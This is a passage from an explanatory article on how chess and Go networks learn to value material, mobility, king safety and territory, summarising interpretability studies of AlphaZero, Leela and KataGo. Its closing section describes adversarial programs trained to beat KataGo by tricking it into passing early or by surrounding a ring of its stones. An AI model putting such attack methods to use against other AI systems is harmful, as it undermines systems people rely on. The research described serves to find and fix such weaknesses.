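| Black's legal moves | 34 | 20 |
| Legal moves of Black's queen | 7 | 2 |
| Shannon's score, without the terms for weak pawns | −0.9 | −1.8 |

White has one piece fewer but almost as many moves as before, while Black has 14 fewer moves. Shannon's formula still scores the trade as a loss for White, because the change in mobility adds 1.1 pawns and the lost material subtracts 2. It also counts Black's queen as nine pawns, as before. An evaluation function would favor the sacrifice only if it gave much more weight to these particular lost moves or much less value to this particular queen.

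The position after the sacrifice was not yet won, however. In *Black knight*, Keene analyses the game with a much later version of Stockfish and identifies Black's 49th move as the decisive error. Black moved a rook to f8, which shut the queen in. Moving the king there instead would have left g8 free for the queen, and Black would have had no particular difficulties.

If Keene is right, AlphaZero's search cannot have found a forced win when it gave up the rook, so AlphaZero must have relied on its estimates of the positions where the search stopped. This makes the game better evidence of a learned valuation than a sacrifice that leads to checkmate in five moves would be. But the valuation may have overrated AlphaZero's position against perfect defence, because the players in its training games were fallible and a cramped position gave them more chances to go wrong.

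### Boxing in a king

In another game in Sadler and Regan's book, AlphaZero plays Black and has an advanced pawn on a3, which Sadler considered one of Black's main strengths. AlphaZero lets White's knight take the pawn and uses the time to advance pawns on the other side of the board. When one of them reaches g3, it takes two squares away from White's king and forces White's bishop to retreat. The loss of the a-pawn also opens a column for AlphaZero's rooks. A black bishop later cuts off the king's remaining way out, and AlphaZero exchanges White's more active pieces, leaving White with mostly passive ones.

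In the final position, White's king has one legal move. White's knight on f6 has eight, the most a knight can have, but none of them stops Black's c-pawn from becoming a queen. A program that measured mobility by counting moves would have rated that knight highly. AlphaZero left it there and won on the other side of the board, which suggests that its estimates depend on what the moves can achieve.

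AlphaZero also gave up its own active pieces in those exchanges. This makes sense if it valued pieces for what they contributed to winning rather than accumulating material or options for their own sake, because a player gains from trading one active piece for another when the opponent needs theirs more. Since one player's win is the other's loss, taking a good move away from the opponent can also help as much as gaining one. Shannon's mobility term already weighted the two equally.

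Sadler and Regan chose both games, which AlphaZero won, to illustrate a theme, so they don't show how often such sacrifices fail. The sacrifices cannot have failed very often, since AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, according to Keene. Sacrifices that AlphaZero's search examined but it did not play are harder to study. Leela, which has the same basic design, sometimes does not play a sacrifice even though its network has already computed the winning continuation.

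### What sets the rate of exchange

Matthew Lai, who wrote Giraffe and later worked on AlphaZero, gave Sadler and Regan a possible explanation. A traditional engine applies its mobility term in almost every position, so programmers have to keep the weight low to avoid distorting the evaluation where mobility hardly matters. A neural network can learn when mobility matters and give it a large weight only then. Lai added that AlphaZero maximises its expected score, so it is less tied to the material balance.

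That would be a compiled valuation of the context-dependent kind. But Lai described what a network could learn, not what anyone had found inside this one, and AlphaZero's search may produce some of the same behaviour. Unlike Stockfish's minimax search, AlphaZero's search averages over all the lines it has examined, with more weight on those it has examined more often. Suppose the opponent has one good reply, after which AlphaZero expects to score 0.5, and several bad ones, after which it expects 0.9. Minimax gives the position 0.5. If AlphaZero has spent 80% of its simulations on the good reply, its average is

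0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.

AlphaZero's search averages the evaluations of the positions it explores, which raises the score of moves that leave the opponent few good replies, even if the network's evaluation does not reward restricting the opponent. This effect shrinks as the search concentrates on the best reply. Sadler and Regan believe this averaging is one reason for AlphaZero's unusual style. Separating its effect from that of the network's evaluation would require running the same network with both averaging and minimax search.

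### Finding a concept in the lines AlphaZero rejects

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for differences between the network's activations along a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and along one that it examined but rated worse. The probing study, by contrast, started from human concepts.

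A concept here is a direction in the space of activations, given by a vector v. Write z⁺ₜ for the activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of the rejected one. The method looks for the v that makes

Σ|vᵢ| as small as possible, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T.

The product v·z measures how strongly a position shows the concept, so the condition requires the preferred line to show at least as much of it as the rejected line at every step. Minimising the sum makes v sparse, like the earlier probes. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition, so the method needs some minimum gap in practice. The researchers also added rejected lines that branch off later, which rules out more accidental solutions.

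They also allowed for preventive plans, in which AlphaZero may choose a line because it avoids an increase in some concept, such as the loss of a piece, and reversed the inequality for these plans. They left out pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them might have been arbitrary.

Schut and colleagues reason that a plan in a particular position has instrumental goals, such as capturing a certain piece or controlling more of the board. Their method relies on this assumption and cannot confirm it. A layer with 16,384 activations also has so many directions that some vector will nearly always separate one line of play from another.

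Filtering the candidate concepts matters more than searching for their vectors. To test whether a concept was teachable, the team collected other positions that met its conditions and looked for an earlier AlphaZero checkpoint that chose the final network's move in fewer than 20% of them. This requirement eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then trained the checkpoint to imitate the final network on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved more than a checkpoint trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It also improved more when both were tested on random positions, so the selected positions may have been better training material in general, not just for the concept they shared.

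To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each vector from patterns of activations in AlphaZero's games, and separately from patterns in human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's patterns gave a smaller error than the human patterns, no matter how many patterns they used. This test removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

One surviving concept shows how much the value of a piece can depend on the position. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats to e3. White can later give up a queen for a bishop and a knight, a loss of three pawns at the usual values. After that trade, White is better if Black's pawn is on h6, because the black king is vulnerable, but lost if the pawn is not there.

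In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero offers a pawn from in front of its own king to gain space, which makes the king less safe. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* includes an example in which AlphaZero, as Black, plays its bishop to f5 on move five (5...Bf5) to control the square e4. From f5 the bishop can capture whatever White puts on e4. The move wins no material, but it makes a central square less useful to White. The preprint also describes a concept that involves restricting the activity of the opponent's pieces.

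According to the preprint, AlphaZero ranks space and activity above material. The queen sacrifice shows why no fixed ranking can be right, since giving up the same material is good in one position and loses in another that differs by a single pawn move.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, which were different for each person. The grandmasters first solved about four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers never explained or labelled the concepts.

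| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The article's standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because with eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain may still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the article suggests.

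The experiment also had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they think players at this level already look for unobvious ideas and are harder to influence this way.

### Whether "activity" is only a commentator's word

AlphaZero might be responding to something that only looks like activity and restriction to a grandmaster. Sadler and Regan knew who had won the games they described in these terms, and extra mobility can be a by-product of winning, as it may have been in Slater's statistics.

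In the transfer experiment, the vectors came from AlphaZero's own preferences among lines, and the grandmasters improved without being given verbal labels such as "activity". If the improvement came from the concepts, the puzzles for each concept share a pattern that doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. But the experiment doesn't show that the descriptions are accurate. Schut and colleagues wrote the descriptions themselves and warn that such labels oversimplify. The preprint also includes a concept that seems to trade material for space, the kind of trade most relevant here, but the grandmaster who studied it failed to learn it.

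Measures with fixed definitions better justify the terms "activity" and "control". Black's legal moves, which can be counted without interpreting the game, fell from 34 to 20 after the rook sacrifice. Schut and colleagues also compared the concept behind the queen sacrifice with Stockfish's formulas and found a positive link from the concept to White's space. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* had used some of these formulas for its probes. These findings do not establish that AlphaZero sacrifices material because of a signal for space or restriction. Researchers could test that by weakening the signal inside the network, without altering its estimate of material, and checking whether AlphaZero still sacrifices the rook.

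## Leela Chess Zero: a preference for safe moves that overrides a computed win

Researchers changed signals inside Leela Chess Zero's network to test what causes or prevents sacrifices. They found positions where a winning sacrifice is the top move partway through the network but not in the output. Reducing the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats restored the sacrifice in most of these positions.

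### Looking ahead without search

The Leela network in these experiments is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and about 100 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, units called attention heads pass information between squares, and a feed-forward step then processes each square on its own. The policy head scores a move using only the final activations on the move's starting and destination squares. Most of the experiments use the network without search.

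*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether Leela's network takes future moves into account. The researchers collected about 22,500 Lichess puzzles that Leela solves and a much smaller network does not. In one of them, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

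Their main method is activation patching. They make a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer works. They then run the network on the original puzzle but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the winning move becomes less likely, that square held information the network needed. The researchers chose changes that barely affected the smaller network's output, because a simple rule of thumb would probably miss them too.

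They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average. In the example, then, the network's choice of the knight move depends on what it has computed about h4, which no piece has reached yet.

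One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry this information back to the first move. It has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. Zeroing the single weight that links the third move's square to the first move's square lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had much less effect. A probe also predicted the third move's landing square from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

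Jenner and colleagues tested only hard puzzles and followed only one line of play in each. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replies on the square the first move went to, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, and the effects were stronger in those puzzles. The evidence for look-ahead is therefore strongest for sacrifices.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz extended the analysis to later moves. Patching the fifth move's square still affected the network's choice of move in most types of puzzle, but a probe predicted the seventh move only slightly better than it did from a random network. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made the network switch to the other, so the network seems to compute something about both.

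### A winning move that disappears

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek read a choice of move from every layer of the same network. For layer 8, for example, they remove what the later layers add, keep the steps that rescale the activations, and feed the result to the policy head. The choices get better with depth. In a tournament between the layers, layer 0 was rated 609, layer 10 1082, layer 13 1670 and the full network 2268.

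The ranking of moves also changes a great deal on the way, and in some puzzles the right move comes first in an earlier layer but not in the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". In one, Black can take a piece on f1 with the queen, giving check, and force mate on the next move. These are the network's probabilities for that move and for the three it ends up ranking highest:

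| Move | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output | Chance of winning after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% | 0.3% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.2% |
| Rook to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 13.3% | 0.3% |

The last column shows the network's value-head evaluation of the position after each move. The three quiet moves all lose, and Stockfish evaluates Black as more than four pawns behind after each.

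Forgotten puzzles are common. Sandmann and colleagues filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner's team had and found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the first move had been played.

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player's material drops below its starting level at some point. The filter inflates this figure because it removes puzzles that a weak network can solve, and sacrifices are hard for weak networks. In an unfiltered set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. The right move is usually a check or a capture, and in 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead.

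### Had the network calculated the win?

An early layer could pick the right move by luck. In the example above, taking on f1 is already the top move after layer 0, when the network has hardly combined any information from different squares. Early layers tend to favour captures, and captures are often right in puzzles.

To test for this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found similar patterns. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could use for patching, the third move's square had more influence than nearly all random squares. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In the mate on f1, cutting the single weight in layer 12 reduced the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the small probability the network still gave that move depended largely on look-ahead.

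A stricter test covered 2,068 forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the right move was still on top at layer 13. Cutting the same weight removed the right move from the top in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% for cutting the other 4,095 weights. Also cutting a similar weight in layer 13 raised the share from 29.9% to 44.4%. These are minimum figures, since the information can travel by other routes. The results establish that many of the missed wins depended on look-ahead, but not that all 8,648 did.

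In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step must have displaced it.

### Which moves each layer favours

To find out what replaces the winning moves, Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's choices would affect the handwritten terms of Stockfish 8, the same terms that the AlphaZero probes used. For a term c, such as the safety of the player's own king, they calculated

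Δc = Σ π(m) · (c after move m − c before it)

where π(m) is the probability that a layer gives to move m, and the sum runs over all legal moves. This is the average change in the term if the player picks a move at random from the layer's probabilities.

Suppose a position has two legal moves, one that improves king safety by 20 centipawns and another that reduces it by 30. A layer that gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% has a Δc of 14 − 9 = 5 centipawns. If the next layer gives them 90% and 10%, its Δc is 18 − 3 = 15. The position has not changed, but the second layer has a stronger preference for king safety. Probes instead measure whether the network represents king safety at all.

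The researchers averaged Δc over 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. From about layer 11, the preference shifts towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. These are ordinary positions, not puzzles, so the shift is part of how the network usually plays.

### Steering against safety

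A shift towards safety could accompany the missed wins without causing them. Sandmann and colleagues therefore changed the activations directly:

h′ = h + α · n · v

Here h is a square's activations at some layer, and v is the direction that most increases the final output's preference for a concept, averaged over ordinary positions. n is the average length of the activations at that layer, and α sets the size and sign of the change along v, so a negative α weakens the preference.

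The best setting, a strength of α = −0.5 at layer 13, reduced the network's preference for limiting the opponent's threats. Among puzzles in the unfiltered set of 10,000 that were not used to choose the strength, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Over the whole set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles.

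Any large push might disrupt the last layer and let the earlier choice through, so the researchers also tried 50 random directions, with the strength chosen in the same way. Three of the four safety-related concepts did substantially better than these at every layer. Skipping the last layer and using the choice from layer 13 finds the right first move in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 71.7% for steering. It also fails in 23.3% of the puzzles the full network solves, a much higher rate than with steering.

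Steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the unfiltered set, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that nearly half of the 519 new solutions came from the second group, where no earlier layer had found a correct move to restore. Steering probably makes the network more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles but might well lose points in ordinary games, where most sacrifices are bad.

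### What training asked for

The search that Leela's policy head learned to imitate almost always finds these sacrifices, so imitating it does not explain why the network neglects them. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had produced the network's training data. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the right move, which had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would have pushed the network strongly towards the solution, but they probably never came up.

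The last layer is still useful overall, even on difficult puzzles. The choice read from layer 13 fits the search result better than the final output does in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of the solved ones. The reported training losses, averaged over both groups, are 1.21 for layer 13 and 0.98 for the final output, where lower is better. Because the preference is right much more often than it is wrong, training is unlikely to remove it.

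Search usually corrects the mistake. The table shows how often the engine plays the right first move in forgotten puzzles, by the number of positions it is allowed to search and the layer that supplies the policy.

| Search budget (positions) | Policy from the output | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

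The policy head guides the search, so its preference for safe moves makes the search slower to find the win. Once the search tries the winning move, the value head usually gives the new position a high score, and the search then visits that move more often.

### A means that outlasts its usefulness

Leela's training rewards it for winning and for predicting its own search, but not for keeping its king safe. Its preference for safe moves must therefore have developed because such moves usually help it win. In the forgotten puzzles, this preference overrides a win that the network has in many cases already computed. The preference fits the description of a compiled valuation that the network keeps applying where it is wrong.

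The network's moves do not support the stronger claim that it has come to value safety for its own sake, because many of them are unsafe. On average, the policy gives 27% of its probability in these puzzles to moves that leave the player more than two pawns behind, and only 17% to the solution. A player who cared about safety would have no reason to retreat the queen to c8 and lose when mate was available. "Safety" here refers to short-term features of a move, such as leaving the opponent fewer immediate threats. The policy seems to habitually choose moves with these features whether or not they make the player safer.

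The value head appears at first to be free of the problem, since in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles it gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the policy's move. A program that tried each move and compared the values, as the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues does, would avoid most of these mistakes.

But in this comparison, the value head evaluates the position after the sacrifice. In the puzzle position, its average estimate of the chance of winning is only 21.6%, and it rises to 75.6% after the right move. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the low figure to the policy's own choices, since a player who is likely to miss the win is less likely to win. However, the value head learned from games played with search, which nearly always finds these moves, so by that standard 21.6% is much too low. Both heads underrate the win before the sacrifice.

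The label "safety" also depends on the choice of proxies. Sandmann and colleagues themselves grouped the four Stockfish terms under this label, and the term that fits it best, the safety of the player's own king, was the least effective. It helped only in the last layers and raised the solve rate to 90.9% at most. The other three, which concern threats and the enemy king, reached between 91.8% and 92.4%.

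These terms may work partly because they identify captures, checks and sacrifices, which make up the first move of the solution in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles. Stockfish terms that better distinguish such moves from others also tended to steer better, with a moderate correlation of 0.45. But three of the safety-related terms steered better than this correlation predicts, so a preference for certain types of move is not the whole explanation.

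### A missed mate in a second network

Forgotten puzzles also occur in four other Leela networks, but Sandmann and colleagues did the steering in only one. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a related case in a newer Leela network, BT4. They broke its computation down into thousands of features, each responding to a particular board pattern, and altered individual features to see how the network's choice of move changed.

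In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8%. The mate works because a white bishop on d3 supports the queen and no black rook defends h7. BT4 has features for both facts. One marks squares that an enemy rook defends, and when the researchers copied it onto h7, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%. When they subtracted twice the contribution of three features that carry the bishop's control to h7, it fell to 0.7%.

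Lin and colleagues then removed a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate. The probability of the mate rose to 90.6%, about the same as when they took the pawn itself off the board. They conclude that the network had overestimated its defensive resources and become complacent.

Their explanation does not fully fit the steering results. Leela found more sacrifices when steered to give less weight to the opponent's threats, but BT4 found the mate when removing the pawn feature made White's position appear more dangerous. The extra danger may simply have made the alternatives look bad, since the probability of the pawn capture dropped from 35.8% to 1.2%. The individual steps in the explanation are also weak. Changing a feature related to queen exchanges, which the researchers consider part of the cause, raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage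 points.

### Safe moves and open options

The override seems to have more to do with immediate danger than with the number of available moves. A sacrifice gives up a piece and often cannot be undone, so a preference for safe moves could look like a preference for keeping resources and options. The two can conflict, however, because a check leaves the opponent with few legal replies, and 76.9% of the solutions to forgotten puzzles begin with one. If the late layers mainly favoured restricting the opponent, they should make these moves more likely. Sandmann and colleagues also steered with Stockfish's terms for material, mobility and space, and the effects were smaller and less consistent than those of the terms for threats.

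Studies of individual features have so far found the components of piece activity more clearly than any overall measure of it. The features Lin and colleagues list include several for the squares a king, knight or bishop can reach, but none for a side's total mobility. *Chessformer* (2026) examines Maia-3, a transformer trained to imitate human players, and finds features for forks and pins that activate most strongly on the squares involved.

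Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so researchers can change its skill level without retraining it. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) switched off each of the model's 128 attention heads in turn at ratings from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, the heads that mattered most for a move lay deeper in the network. The shift was 0.88 layers for knight forks of the king and queen, and between 0.52 and 0.55 layers for similar forks by pawns, bishops and rooks.

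The shift was no larger for sacrifices that solve a puzzle than for the best other move in the same position. Litman therefore found no sign that Leela uses especially deep attention heads to find sacrifices at higher ratings. The experiment did not test the feed-forward steps, where Leela's last layer most often displaces the winning move.

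## Go: liberties, influence and territory

Leela's preference for safe moves in chess concerns threats over the next move or two. In Go, a group of stones can be safe for the rest of the game or already lost, and much of a player's skill is telling which. Go networks learn to judge this well in ordinary positions, but in one rare kind of position, programs far stronger than any human misjudge it so badly that amateurs can beat them.

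### Liberties and eyes

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in a corner. The opponent captures a chain by filling all its liberties. A chain with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move. A group may consist of several chains that support one another.

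A chain's liberties are the empty points adjacent to it. As with mobility in chess, a higher count usually helps, but it doesn't reliably show whether the chain is safe.

Suppose Black has ten stones in a row, well away from the edge. The chain has 22 liberties, ten on each side and one at each end. White has safe stones on every point just beyond these liberties. Black cannot break out or capture anything, so the chain is dead, and White can fill the chain's liberties one by one.

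If Black has a chain in the corner, with stones on b1, d1, a2, b2, c2 and d2, and White has filled every point around the outside, the chain has only two liberties, a1 and c1. White would have to fill both to capture it, but a white stone on either point would have no liberties. The rules forbid placing a single stone without liberties unless it captures something, so White can't play on either point.

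Empty points like a1 and c1 are called eyes, and a group with two separate eyes is permanently safe. The row of ten has no eyes, because each of its 22 liberties touches a white stone.

In a fight, experts count a group's "fighting liberties", the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture it, rather than just the empty points next to it. David Wu, who created the Go program KataGo, describes this count in a comment on Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023). If a group has two liberties, but one is an eye and the opponent can enter the other only after a preparatory move, capturing the group takes three moves. The same group may have more fighting liberties against one neighbour than against another. Wu therefore expects a strong network to track something much fuzzier than the number of empty points.

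### Territory and influence

Under area scoring, a player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection that only their stones surround. White also gets komi, a fixed bonus for moving second that is usually about 7.5 points.

On a 7×7 board, suppose Black has a wall of stones along the fourth column and White has one along the fifth. Black's area is four columns, or 28 points, and White's is three columns, or 21, so Black leads by seven points before komi. If Black adds another stone behind the wall, Black's area is still 28, because the stone occupies a point that already counted.

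The main difference from chess is that controlled space counts directly toward the score in Go, while in chess it matters only if it helps a player win. Territory is still only part of the goal in Go, because a win by half a point is still a win. A program that learns only from wins and losses, like AlphaZero, is not rewarded for taking more territory once the result is certain.

Liberties serve this goal by keeping stones on the board. Influence, the effect of strong stones on the open area around them, also serves it. A wall facing an empty part of the board surrounds nothing yet, but it helps its owner in later fights there and may become the border of a territory. If the opponent settles safely in front of the wall, it loses its influence and counts only for its own stones.

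Territory also depends on which groups survive. If White captures a chain of 20 black stones and keeps the points they stood on, the margin changes by 40 points, because Black loses 20 and White gains 20. Black may also lose the area that the chain enclosed. Misjudging whether a large group is alive can therefore decide the game.

### Territory inside a network

KataGo, which Wu released in 2019, learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does, but it has extra training targets. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe one of them, which is to predict which player will own each point at the end of the game. Write oᵢ for the probability that Black will own point i minus the probability that White will. Black's expected winning margin is then

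Σ oᵢ − komi,

summed over all 361 points of the board. A point that is certain to be Black's adds 1 to this sum, and a point that could go either way adds 0.

A finished game has only one result, but it has an owner for each of the board's 361 points, so predicting ownership gives the network far more to learn from. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo uses these predictions only to speed up training, not to choose its moves. The researchers saw the benefit when they trained an opponent for KataGo from random weights, because the extra targets let it learn even from its early games, nearly all of which it lost.

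Wu trained KataGo to predict ownership, so finding ownership in the network does not show that it learned about territory on its own. An older network gives better evidence, because Wu trained it only to predict the next move in human games and never gave it a result or a score. Wu inspected its activations and found a pattern that a Go player would recognise as predicted ownership. The human players were fighting for territory, so estimating it would help a network predict their moves. But this is one expert's interpretation of a picture of the activations, with no probe or causal test to confirm it.

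Removing stones can show how KataGo's value head combines them. Removing pieces one at a time, as in the chess experiments on piece value, gives too little credit to spares that can replace one another. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, dealt with this by choosing ten stones in a position and evaluating every combination of them. If v is the network's log odds that White will win, the joint effect of two stones is

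I = v(both) − v(only the first) − v(only the second) + v(neither).

If either stone alone is enough to save a white group, and saving it adds 2 to the log odds, then I = 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. The value is negative because the second stone adds nothing once the first is in place. Zhou and colleagues also fitted separate terms for sets of stones in which any one stone has the full effect.

Between 80% and 85% of the possible combinations of stones had almost no effect on KataGo's estimate. Most of those that mattered involved many stones, which makes them specific to one position and hard to reuse in another. The method may be partly responsible for this result. Training games contain about equal numbers of black and white stones, and Zhou and colleagues found that KataGo's estimate becomes biased when they remove many more stones of one colour than the other.

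### Terms from annotated games

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used linear probes like those in the AlphaZero study, but took many of their labels from human comments. They collected about 10,000 games that volunteers had reviewed for weaker players, and used 458,182 comments on games played on full-sized boards. They trained the probes to predict which of 30 common Go terms appeared in the reviewer's comment on each position.

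One of the two probed networks had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, a far stronger program trained by self-play. Each score below is the chance that a probe gives a higher rating to a random position whose comment contains the term than to one whose comment doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
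|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repeated capture and recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | Row of adjacent stones | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | Threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |

These scores are modest partly because reviewers often discuss moves that nobody played and seldom mention an eye that both players can see. When Tomlin and colleagues instead used fixed rules to label cuts, eyes, ladders and walls, the average score rose to 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF. These patterns were easiest to read in the early layers, and the terms from comments in the later ones. A comment reflects what a reviewer considered important in the whole position, and working that out would take more computation than detecting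 four stones in a row.

A probe can score highly for reasons that have little to do with the concept. "Opponents", which the researchers included as an ordinary word for comparison, scored 0.85 and 0.89, well above "eye" and "atari". Pincers are played in the opening, so a probe could predict "pincer" fairly well by recognising that the board is nearly empty. The imitation network also receives liberty counts as input, which are almost enough to tell whether a stone is in atari. ELF does not receive them, so its score for atari is better evidence that training produced the information. The researchers ran no causal test and did not try to write a rule for influence, which they considered too vague.

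Press and Golubev also had language models write yes-or-no rules for Go, using KataGo instead of Stockfish to judge the test positions. Several rules estimated territory or influence. One added up the stones near each point, and another compared which side had the majority in boxes of two sizes. Others concerned safety. One compared how many stones each side had in groups with only one or two liberties. It would count the corner chain with two eyes as weak, although White can never capture it.

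The models' rules therefore include both the goal and the main means of reaching it, but they explain only a little of what makes one move better than another. Each set of rules was scored by the lowest of three accuracies on small sets of new positions. The best set averaged 0.314, while random answers would average about 0.35. The rules also come from outside KataGo, so they can show that safety and territory predict its evaluations, but not how its network computes them.

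### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

In a ladder, the attacker puts a chain in atari, the defender extends it by one stone to gain a liberty, and the attacker puts it in atari again from the other side. The chain grows in a zigzag across the board until it reaches the edge and is captured. But if the defender already has a stone in its path, called a ladder breaker, the chain can connect to it and escape, so whether the attacker should start a ladder can depend on one distant stone.

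Human beginners quickly learn to judge whether a ladder works, but this has long been difficult for Go programs, and many, including KataGo, use a separate calculation to help. Du studied Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero that has no such calculation. In 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether a breaker was present, the network's policy head gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

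Du then ran the network on a board without a breaker, but replaced some of the network's activations with those from the matching board with a breaker. The network has 40 blocks, each with 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Replacing a single channel in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the breaker's effect on the log probability, enough to lower the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. Replacing the next most important channel produced 15.7% of the effect.

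This test is causal, so it shows that the policy head depends on a stored prediction of the ladder's outcome. The prediction also forms early. Information can travel only two points per block in this network, and the channel responds to the ladder breaker almost as soon as the breaker's effect could reach it. The network has learned a shortcut that gives the outcome directly, without playing out the chase move by move, which makes the ladder a small, clear example of a compiled valuation.

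However, the shortcut is not general. Leela Zero has separate mechanisms for ladders running in different directions, although the rules of Go treat all four directions alike, and Du examined only one of these mechanisms. The test positions also used the simplest kind of breaker, a single stone. Du identified 154 combinations of block and channel that contribute to the verdict, but together they accounted for only about 40% of the channel's effect.

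### A ring of stones that looks safe

Wang and colleagues searched for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program to beat it. This program learned only from its games against KataGo and could query KataGo's network during search to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attacker they trained exploited the scoring rules. It left a few doomed stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed as if the game were over. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead, but the computer rules award a player only empty points that no enemy stone borders, so KataGo got nothing for most of its territory. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

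They then trained a new attacker against the corrected program, and it found a much deeper flaw. The researchers explain on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that the attacker builds a group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and slowly fills its liberties. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring and loses dozens of stones at once.

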